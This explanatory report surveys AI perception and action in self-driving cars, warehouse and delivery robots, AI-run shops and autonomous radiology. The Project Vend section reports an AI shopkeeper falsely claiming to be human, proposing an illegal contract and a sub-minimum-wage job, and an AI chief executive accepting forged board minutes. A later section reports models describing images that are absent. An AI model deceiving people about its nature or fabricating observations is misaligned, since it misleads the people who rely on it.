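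On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was using patrol cars, without cones, to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared. In Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car approaches the stopped line, edges towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitates, and falls back into line after officers close the gap. It almost certainly detected the patrol cars, since it didn't hit them. But it seems to have missed that they were there to stop it, which the human drivers could tell from the patrol cars' formation and from each other's behaviour. This is an inference from video, because Waymo hasn't published an engineering account.

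On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that before California lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A recall of all 4,488 cars followed, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

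Waymo filed another recall at the same time, over intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The car had seen and understood the gesture, but the software may have dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared, whereas a human driver would have remembered it for a few seconds. Similarly, the models Kim and colleagues tested usually named a gesture correctly but often still chose the wrong response.

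Flooding also caused a recall in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers cars that could detect standing water on a faster road and slow down, but might not stop, so the error was in assessing the danger. Distance sensors help little here because muddy water hides the road surface. People guess the depth from the kerb or from a stalled car ahead.

In these cases, the cars mostly detected the solid objects but misinterpreted what they meant for driving. A company could test this by replaying each incident in simulation with a corrected description of the scene and checking whether the software then chose the right action. None of the recall reports includes such a test.

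Controlled input can remove some of the trouble. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo began identifying planned closures in advance so that its cars don't have to rely on reading the signs. California's new rules go further and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and not enter, Sierra Daily News reports. Both measures depend on someone entering the closure into a system and on a contractor putting the cones where the plan says. They don't help at first with an unexpected hazard, such as a ladder in the road, because a patrol officer will deal with it before filing anything.

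### One helper, many cars

The wrong answer in Austin drew attention to who the helpers are, and School Bus Fleet describes a Senate investigation into how driverless-car companies use them. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about every 43 cars.

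| | Cars per assistant on duty | Share of a car's time that one assistant could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, a former rival, 2023 | 15 to 20 | 5% to 7% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 43 | 2.3% |

Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 4%, 43 cars would need 1.7 assistants. Waymo had one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, so its cars must have needed help less often than that, unless many of them were parked. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock and about 400,000 rides a week, Waymo had less than two minutes of assistant time per ride, including time spent waiting for a question.

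One remote assistant can serve 43 cars because assistants don't watch the cars. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request to a queue that the assistants share. The arrangement is therefore only as good as the software's ability to detect its own uncertainty. In Austin, the software did request help. Among the freeway incidents, the Phoenix cars that failed to recognize a closure presumably detected no uncertainty, and adding assistants would not have changed that.

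Remote assistants can share a queue of requests from many cars as long as the cars need help independently. If each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, about 30 assistants are busy at once, and a team of 70 will almost always be enough. But if a tenth of the fleet asks at the same moment, those 70 people have 300 requests to answer. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up, replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. A hospital that planned to have one nurse check the doubtful cases from many machines would have the same problem after a bus crash, when many such cases could arrive at once.

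Companies have little financial reason to eliminate their last remote assistants. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, one for every 43 cars costs about 70 cents per car-hour, far less than a taxi driver's wage. Waymo could afford to send every uncertain case involving a school bus to two assistants and keep the car stopped unless both say it can go.

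## Robots at work, and a shop managed by an AI

A driverless car has to avoid touching things, but robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes have to pick things up, hand them over and get through doors, so they can fail because of poor manipulation as well as poor perception. These places also differ in how much people can arrange them to suit a robot. Amazon can redesign its shelves, a hospital can map its corridors but can't keep them clear, and families leave things like shoes on the stairs.

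### A warehouse built around its machines

Amazon's warehouses keep stock in tall fabric shelf units called pods. Small robots steer by markers on the floor and carry the pods to stations, where a worker fits new items into whatever gaps are left. Workers do this more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a robot that Amazon built for the task, which had put away more than 500,000 items in one large warehouse.

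Much of the station exists to simplify the robot's input. A person takes each item out of its crate, rejects liquids and damaged goods, and lays the item on a conveyor with its shortest side upright. Cameras photograph each item alone, and it waits in one of 32 slots in a wall. The pod stops at a known position in front of fixed cameras. Software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin, matches a waiting item to a gap and chooses a movement. One machine turns the item to the correct angle, and another hooks aside the elastic bands across the bin. A robot arm then uses a thin metal plank to push the bin's contents along and feeds the item in from conveyor belts built into its gripper.

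Amazon's engineers chose to control the robot's input. The robot never has to find an item in a heap or notice that a box is open, because the person at the conveyor has already done so. In return, Amazon has to pay that person and install several special machines at each station, and the design aims to handle only 80% of the warehouse's items. Some of the perception problem remains. The bands that stop goods falling out while the pods move are half transparent and interfere with ordinary depth cameras, so Amazon trained its own software to see past them.

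Human observers labelled the outcome of 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | All attempts | Gap already there | Robot had to make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item put away correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item kept in the gripper for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Something dropped, damaged or left askew | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In March 2025 each robot put away 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. One person feeds three robots, so the robots put away about 670 items for each hour that person worked, nearly three times as many as a person put away by hand. This comparison excludes the work of people who clear jams and handle the goods the robots can't take. At these rates, each robot dropped about ten items an hour on the floor.

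The progress is still striking. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, compared with about 400 an hour for a person. The contest tested picking rather than stowing. Its robots also had no purpose-built station, so some of the gain since then comes from the station.

Some warehouse jobs don't require sight. *Eluna* (2026) describes a language-model agent that oversees robotic conveyors in a working warehouse by following a written procedure and reading live dashboard figures, which come from the conveyors' sensors. It has processed about 8,000 triggers and issued 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Specialists who reviewed its work found that it had followed the procedure correctly, and traced the remaining errors to gaps in the procedure and to poor data.

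### A hospital corridor

Hospital delivery robots such as Aethon's TUG, a motorized cabinet for meals, linen and medicines, follow a stored map of the building. They avoid obstacles using distance sensors and call the lifts by radio. Moxi, from Diligent Robotics, also has an arm. By early 2026 the company had counted more than a million deliveries by about 100 robots in American hospitals. The count doesn't show how often somebody had to move a trolley out of the way or rescue a robot.

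The clearest evidence of how disorder affects such a machine comes from an older study, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi's *Robots in Organizations* (2008), which looked at one type of delivery robot at a single hospital. Staff on the maternity units fitted the robot into their routine. On the medical units, traffic and clutter in its path caused breakdowns, staff had little patience for its interruptions, and many resisted it. Better obstacle detection would have helped with some of the clutter, but choosing a good moment to interrupt a nurse requires reading social situations, which models still do less well than people.

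Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, examined the social side of delivery in an office. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), it gave language models control of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The robot had a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so it couldn't fail because of a bad grip. The model took photographs, consulted a map, chose where to drive and exchanged messages with staff. Three people who didn't know the building did the same tasks, using the same tools to steer the robot through a web page.

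| Task | Best model on that task | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and people averaged 95%. A version of Gemini that Google DeepMind had trained further for robots averaged 27%. Each model had five tries at each task, so one success adds 20 percentage points to its score on that task. The zero is more reliable because it covers 30 attempts by six models.

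The camera showed whether the recipient was there, but a model can miss their absence either because it misreads the image or because it never checks whether the person has moved. A sharper picture wouldn't help in the second case. Sharrock and colleagues found no single bottleneck. Grok 4 announced a delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the right bag but turned too far while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. Models often failed to tell stairs from ramps. One model did recognize the stairs, but it drove closer to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

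These models date from 2025, and Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published scores for their successors. GPT-6 Astra matches people on simple spatial questions, so a newer model would probably plan routes much better, but it's harder to guess whether it would notice an empty chair.

### A private home

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. If the robot's software can't do a chore, a company employee in a virtual-reality headset can steer it at a time the owner has agreed to. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, a person steered it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

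This help is much more expensive than the help Waymo's cars receive, because an operator who moves a robot's arms can serve only one robot at a time. In effect, the household has hired a cleaner who works slowly from another building. The software has to take over most of the movements before the owner saves any labour.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

The software that would replace the operator is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It receives one or more camera images, often including one from the robot's wrist, and an instruction such as "put the closed cup in the bowl". Many VLAs also receive the current angles of the robot's joints. A multimodal model turns these inputs into vectors, and an action head turns the vectors into numbers that control the motors. A simple tabletop arm needs six numbers per step. A robot with two arms, two grippers and a moving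 head and torso might need 18.

The action head produces a chunk of perhaps 8 to 50 steps at a time, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model processes new images. Some action heads calculate the whole chunk in one pass, some generate it piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and others start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement. The training data are mostly demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task while software records the images and joint positions. Training adjusts the model until it predicts what the person did next.

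Developers such as Figure and Google DeepMind put a language model above the VLA to break a request into steps. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, calls this upper layer the decision-making core of the robot. Progress has been quick. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was useful mainly as an adviser. That month, a team of non-experts using it did more with a robot dog than a team without it (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release in 2026, it and similar models matched or beat specially trained ones on many robot benchmarks.

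The survey describes how the layers should divide the work. Suppose a grasping program reports that it has picked up a cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The general model infers that the handle hid the grasping point, moves the camera to see the cup from another side, and tries a different grasp. Meanwhile, a fast control loop keeps the robot stable, because the general model is too slow to balance it. The survey also warns against comparing published scores too closely, since studies of Astra on the same benchmark gave it different background knowledge and move limits.

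### Familiar rooms and new ones

Companies often report results from settings familiar to the robot. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where the same parts arrive in the same racks. Laboratory results can also make robots look more capable than they would be in production. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) cautions that scenes, objects and success criteria are more forgiving in the laboratory.

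Independent tests measure performance on familiar and new tasks separately. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) trained several VLAs on 1,200 demonstrations with a small arm at a table, and ran all its trials in one windowless room with fixed lighting. Its new tasks were only new combinations of familiar elements. For example, the robot had handled other upside-down objects and had moved a white cup, but had never been given an instruction about an upside-down white cup.

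| Share of trials successful | Familiar combinations | New combinations | New combinations, object named plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 68.3% | 40.7% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 67.5% | 44.3% | 81.7% |

The first column covers 120 trials per model, the second 300 and the third 120. Even the scores on familiar trials depended on how the researchers trained the models. When they let training change every part of GR00T instead of freezing its language component, it succeeded in only 25 of 120 familiar trials.

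Scores can fall sharply when the surroundings change as well. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots look for evidence they can't see at the start. A simulated robot stands in a half-circle of shelves and surfaces, too wide to see in one view, and is given 35 tasks. It may have to turn its head, open a container, or turn a can round to read the production date, and then remember what it saw. The robot can move to get a better view, whereas the models in ActiveVision could only look again at a fixed picture.

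Li and colleagues trained each model on the same 100 demonstrations per task. For each task, they then tested it 50 times in scenes like those in training and 50 times in scenes with new backgrounds, new lighting and much more clutter. They also tested four of the models on physical robots, with 20 trials on each of eight tasks.

| Share of tasks completed | Simulation, familiar scenes | Simulation, new scenes | Physical robots |
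|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| SaPaVe | 20.9% | 10.5% | 24.4% |
| MemER | 35.3% | 23.4% | 34.4% |
| Li and colleagues' best model | 63.0% | 47.6% | 55.6% |

Li and colleagues built both the test and the winning model, which probably helped the model win. But their experiments show which of the model's features mattered. Without the ability to turn its head and torso, it completed 0.3% of tasks even in familiar scenes. Without a memory of earlier pictures, a similar version completed 6.1% in new scenes. Saving a picture after every chunk of movement led to 47.6% completion in new scenes, compared with 16.0% when the model saved one whenever it judged that it had begun a new stage of the task. If the model misjudges the stage, it fails to save the picture it will need later.

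Joint-angle readings mattered almost as much as the robot's memory. Without them, success in new scenes fell from 47.6% to 16.9%, even with the same cameras. A robot that has to work out its own posture from pictures tends to jerk between one chunk and the next.

### How much of the failure is sight

ActiveArena's failed runs show that the limit can shift from getting the relevant objects into view to what the robot does afterwards. In 25% of π0.5's failures in new scenes, some relevant objects never came into view. In another 44%, all of them had been in view at some point, but not together in the final view. For the best model, these shares were 3% and 7%. In the other 90% or so of its failures, the final view included everything relevant. The robot may have misread the image, made a bad decision or moved badly, but the analysis doesn't separate these causes.

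*Spa-Bench* allows a rougher division of the same kind. Across 120 matched scenes, π0.5 failed 66 times when the instruction described the object by its position or state, and 20 times when the instruction simply named it. If those 20 failures reflect trouble with movement, about 70% of the 66 came from not working out which object the instruction meant or what to do with it. The share was also about 70% for the other two models. Poor sight caused at most that share, because some of those failures came from misunderstanding the language. When the researchers reworded the same descriptions, success fell by a further 7 to 15 points.

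Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave the robots instructions with no valid target, such as asking for the object in a position that didn't exist. On two of the tasks, all three models moved in every such trial. In new counting tasks, however, the models failed all of a combined 150 trials, and in 148 of these the arm did nothing. A home robot that picks up the wrong medicine when the right one is missing would be worse than one that stays still.

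Other failure analyses disagree about the main cause, apparently because each test made different things difficult. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which ran 70 real-robot trials per method, found that most failures came from choosing the wrong object and only occasional ones from grip. In *Failing Forward* (2026), which sorted 424 failures by cause, grip was the largest cause, and in 22.6% of them the robot attempted nothing.

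In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of simulated household chores, performed by a robot running the winning model from a 2025 contest. Failure to grasp occurred in more of the tasks than any other error, and it had several causes. A book lying flat on a table, for example, gives the gripper nothing to hold until the robot slides it to the edge. In other cases the robot misjudged the distance, which is a perception error. The experts also saw it put a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

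Success rates from such contests can overstate how well a robot performs. Rasouli and colleagues note that scores depend only on where the target objects end up, so a robot that drops the chopping board loses no points. When they reran the winning model with its published settings, its scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 points. They suspect that tiny differences in lighting and shadow between simulator runs caused the gap.

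Better models seem to get past the early stages of a task. *PACE-Bench* (2026) sorted failures by the stage the robot didn't complete. OpenVLA, an older model, failed 110 times, and in 29% of those failures it never reached or never touched the object. π0.5 failed ten times and always reached the object. It failed three times in grasping and five in putting the object down, and the other two failures didn't fit any stage. Ten failures is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that handling objects becomes the limit once a robot can find them.

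A robot's recovery from an error depends on detecting it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that unstable grips and repeated loops of the same movement persisted across several models. Amazon's stowing robot handles most of its failures better. In about two thirds of them, it detects the problem, keeps hold of the item and sends it back to the waiting wall. It tends to drop items when it doesn't detect that the space is too small or that the item hasn't gone in, and carries on.

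### Touch

Brooks supports his complaint about robots' lack of touch with evidence from people. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He describes an experiment in which a person took several times as long to pick up and light a match after their fingertips were numbed, although the person could see just as well as before. Touch supplies facts about a situation that better cameras won't provide.

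Amazon's robot measures the forces on its plank, so it offers a test of how much touch adds to the cameras. From the cameras alone, it underestimated the space in a bin by 36 millimetres on average. After it pushed against the contents, its average error was close to zero. Software could correct a constant 36-millimetre error without touch, but it couldn't correct the spread of the errors, which only fell from 40 millimetres to 34. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the main problem in tight packing is predicting from the cameras how much room the robot can make, since every failed push wastes a cycle. They also found the forces from thin or squashy items hard to interpret.

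Remote operation is also evidence against Brooks's view. Most remote-control equipment passes on little or no sense of touch, yet people use it to load dishwashers and fold clothes. The cameras must therefore show enough for those tasks, and the software falls short because it lacks the operator's judgment. The five minutes spent on three dishes supports Brooks, though. An operator who could feel a plate slip would presumably work faster, and a home robot is only worth having if it is fast enough.

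A purpose-built tool can also reduce the need for both senses. Amazon's gripper uses belts to feed an item into a bin, so it never has to let go at exactly the right moment, and the plank keeps the new item from rubbing against the old ones. Only about 0.2% of attempts damaged anything. But the gripper can't load a dishwasher, and a home robot would need either many such tools or one very good hand.

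### A manager that relies on people as its eyes and hands

A business can also have software make the decisions while people do the seeing and carrying. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco lunchroom. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people filled the fridge. Its instructions, which Simon Willison quotes in a post on the project, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

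The first version of Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second version, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius a customer database and a record of what it had paid for each item, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. These changes improved its records and procedures, but it still couldn't see the fridge.

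Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a risk for anyone who plans to have one AI system check another.

Only some of the remaining mistakes were related to sight. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A shopkeeper in the room might have seen the thieves, but both proposals were bad even as responses to a written report. Claudius and its chief executive were also ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958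 American law forbids.

Forged evidence was a bigger weakness. An employee persuaded Claudius, without proof, that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system, one of them produced a fake company document and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. According to To Vima, the AI chief executive accepted the minutes and everything became free. The software had read the documents correctly, but a human manager would have asked whether the meeting had taken place and could have walked across the newsroom to find out.

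Andon Labs' next shop, a San Francisco gift shop called Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tom Ryan of RetailWire reports that it had access to the in-store security cameras, a budget of $100,000, a company card, a phone number and email. It chose the concept, the stock and the prices. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff greet people and restock the shelves, while customers who want to buy something pick up a phone and ask Luna. At the company's café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

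Luna's early mistakes included empty front windows and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Of these mistakes, the empty windows are the most likely to have come from not seeing the shop. Anyone arriving for work would walk past them, whereas indoor security cameras probably don't show what a shop looks like from the street. Even so, Luna could have asked an employee for a photograph. Cameras wouldn't have helped much with the schedules and orders, which consist of text and numbers.

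In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and adds that such agents have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them. Luna had the facts about the lateness, but it lacked a reliable memory and didn't act on its own initiative.

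Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that by September the shop was losing money but its staff were content. Many new shops lose money in their first months, so the losses aren't strong evidence against the manager. Even if the cameras showed Luna everything, its two employees would still have work, because somebody has to unpack the candles and shelve them. A robot doing that work would have to handle goods and gaps as awkward as those at Amazon, without the conveyor, the waiting wall or the person who checks each item first.

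## Medical tasks already done without a doctor

In a few medical tasks, software already makes decisions about patients that no doctor checks. American clinics use software to screen for diabetic eye disease, a clinic in Lithuania has installed software that reports normal chest X-rays, and a chatbot in Utah renews prescriptions. The eye and chest systems depend on interpreting images accurately, while the chatbot works almost entirely from text. Laws also differ from place to place, so we can sometimes tell whether doctors remain because the software interprets images poorly or because the rules require them.

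### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy, if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

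*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care practices, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned them to measure the retina's thickness. Expert graders in Wisconsin used these images and scans to decide who really had more than mild disease, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist.

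The software detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it flags) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of people without the disease it clears) was 90.7%. It could read the photographs of 96.1% of patients. Ten of the 33 patients whose photographs it couldn't read had the disease, so a clinic can't assume that a patient with unreadable photographs is free of it.

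The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so most of the 25 cases it missed were less urgent. In earlier studies that used the same standard, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33% to 73% of cases. Those studies had different patients, but even the highest of these rates is below the software's.

The system works largely because its input is controlled. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye, with a set camera. Within seconds, a separate program checks that they show the right part of the retina and are in focus and properly exposed, and prompts a retake if they aren't. About 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed drops to widen the pupil. The diagnostic program then looks for a few known signs, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result.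 Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who will discover any false alarm. Only a negative result takes effect without a doctor, and 25 of the 581 people who received one (4.3%) had the disease.

Software that checks only for diabetic eye disease can miss other eye diseases. Eleven people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software reported diabetic eye disease in five of them, so they would have gone to a specialist anyway. It cleared the other six, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those had some form of glaucoma. An eye specialist would probably have noticed the hollow while checking for diabetic eye disease.

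Accuracy also fell outside the laboratory. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a standard set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop partly to a stricter reference standard, which used pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and partly to photographs taken by staff with little training. So some of the drop comes from stricter grading, and some is a real loss of perception, even with the camera fixed.

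Later studies have been favourable. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, a competing system, caught 95.7% of cases needing referral in 30,405 screenings from the English national programme, and that in a randomized trial autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed the exam to 100%. Makers have also begun to relax the conditions. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version of IDx-DR for a handheld camera that takes one lower-contrast image of each eye. Much of this research comes from the makers. For example, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company that sells another system, AEYE-DS, report on three trials of it with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

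Uptake is modest. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. Over 30 million Americans have diabetes, and at least half of them miss recommended eye exams. To screen everyone who misses an exam each year, 1,000 clinics would each have to see about 15,000 people, or about 60 every working day. The software has been allowed to work alone since 2018, so perception isn't the obstacle. A clinic still has to buy the camera, train someone to use it and find time for the photographs during a visit about something else.

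### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and many show nothing wrong. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images. The Swedish company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026. Its page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that the software signs off the X-rays it classifies as normal and sends all others to a radiologist. In retinal screening, too, only normal results take effect without a doctor.

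The maker of software that clears normal chest films can make it miss less by having it clear only the most obviously normal ones, but it then sends more normal films to the radiologist. The results below come from four studies. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* cover the Danish study, and Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* covers the Finnish one. The British figures come from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), and the Russian ones from a review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

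| Patients and software | Films | Abnormal films caught | Films correctly cleared, as a share of all films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, ChestLink | 1,529 | 99.1% | 7.8% |
| Finnish primary care, ChestLink | 9,579 | 99.8% | about 18% |
| Five British hospitals, Annalise | 63,083 | 97% | 18.5% |
| Russian preventive check-ups | 575,549 | 99.9% | 54.8% |

The last column depends heavily on who the patients are. Most people at a preventive check-up are healthy, while the Danish patients had a mean age of 69 and nearly three quarters of their films were abnormal. The Russian figures look too good, with no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. Vasilev also led that study. In an Indian study that the review covers, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million films but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

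The British trial is the most informative about errors. The software ran for a year without affecting anyone's care, and Storey and colleagues compared its results with the radiologists' reports. Radiologists had reported something abnormal in about 750 of the 12,422 films the software classified as normal. Mislabelled reports caused 412 of these disagreements, and experts judged 31 of the rest to be clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is 31 divided by all the films in the trial. For a hospital that let the software report alone, the relevant rate is 31 divided by the films classified as normal, which no radiologist would see. That rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

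Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In the Danish study, ChestLink flagged nearly 27 percentage points more of the abnormal films than the hospitals' original reports did. That difference may exaggerate how much radiologists miss, because a radiologist can see an old scar and leave it out of the report as irrelevant.

Another common statistic, the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease, can be high even for a weak test when the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives an example from an emergency department, where 99.7% of the patients whom software cleared of a collapsed lung did not have one. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the software missed one of them.

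Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink for check-ups on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The clinic performs about 110,000 chest exams a year. A British hospital could not legally use the software to report X-rays autonomously, however accurate it was, because British radiation rules require a human to sign every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

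There are practical reasons for the British rule, though. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The X-ray doesn't show this history, so a radiologist who reads the request form can give better advice than software that reads only the image. Software could also read the form, if the referring doctor filled it in properly. There is also no agreed definition of "normal", especially for older patients and those recovering from surgery. In a survey Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of people supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

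### General models on hard cases

ChestLink answers one question about one kind of image. A general model accepts any scan and any question, but it is much less reliable. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from Ashoka University in India, tested doctors and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model and an average of 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. It describes a case of appendicitis in which GPT-5 couldn't reliably find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel disease. Gemini found the appendix, described its swollen wall and made the right diagnosis. Much of the improvement on that case came from finding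 the right structure.

The second version has 200 cases and also takes the model's stated confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On correct diagnoses alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The models fell behind because they were often confidently wrong, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the leading models on that list and may well have narrowed the gap.

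A hospital that let software report only high-confidence cases would depend, as Waymo does, on the software's ability to detect its own uncertainty.

*ABRA* (2026) suggests that poor vision accounts for much of AI agents' weakness in radiology. It asked agents to mark abnormalities in a radiology viewing program, either with the findings supplied or with only the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 with the findings and 0.02 without them, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 and 0.03. The best score from images alone was 0.25. Supplying the findings gives away most of the answer, so the high scores mainly show that the agents can operate the program.

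AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expert-written descriptions of chest images raised a model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. Some of that gain probably came from the describers' own reasoning, as with the captions of the three-second clips.

### Answering without the image

High scores on medical image tests can also come from models that aren't using the image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used tests, three of them medical, and asked four leading models the same questions. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their original scores, and they kept the largest share on the medical tests. In a separate set of questions about missing images, the models confidently described details of the absent image more than 60% of the time.

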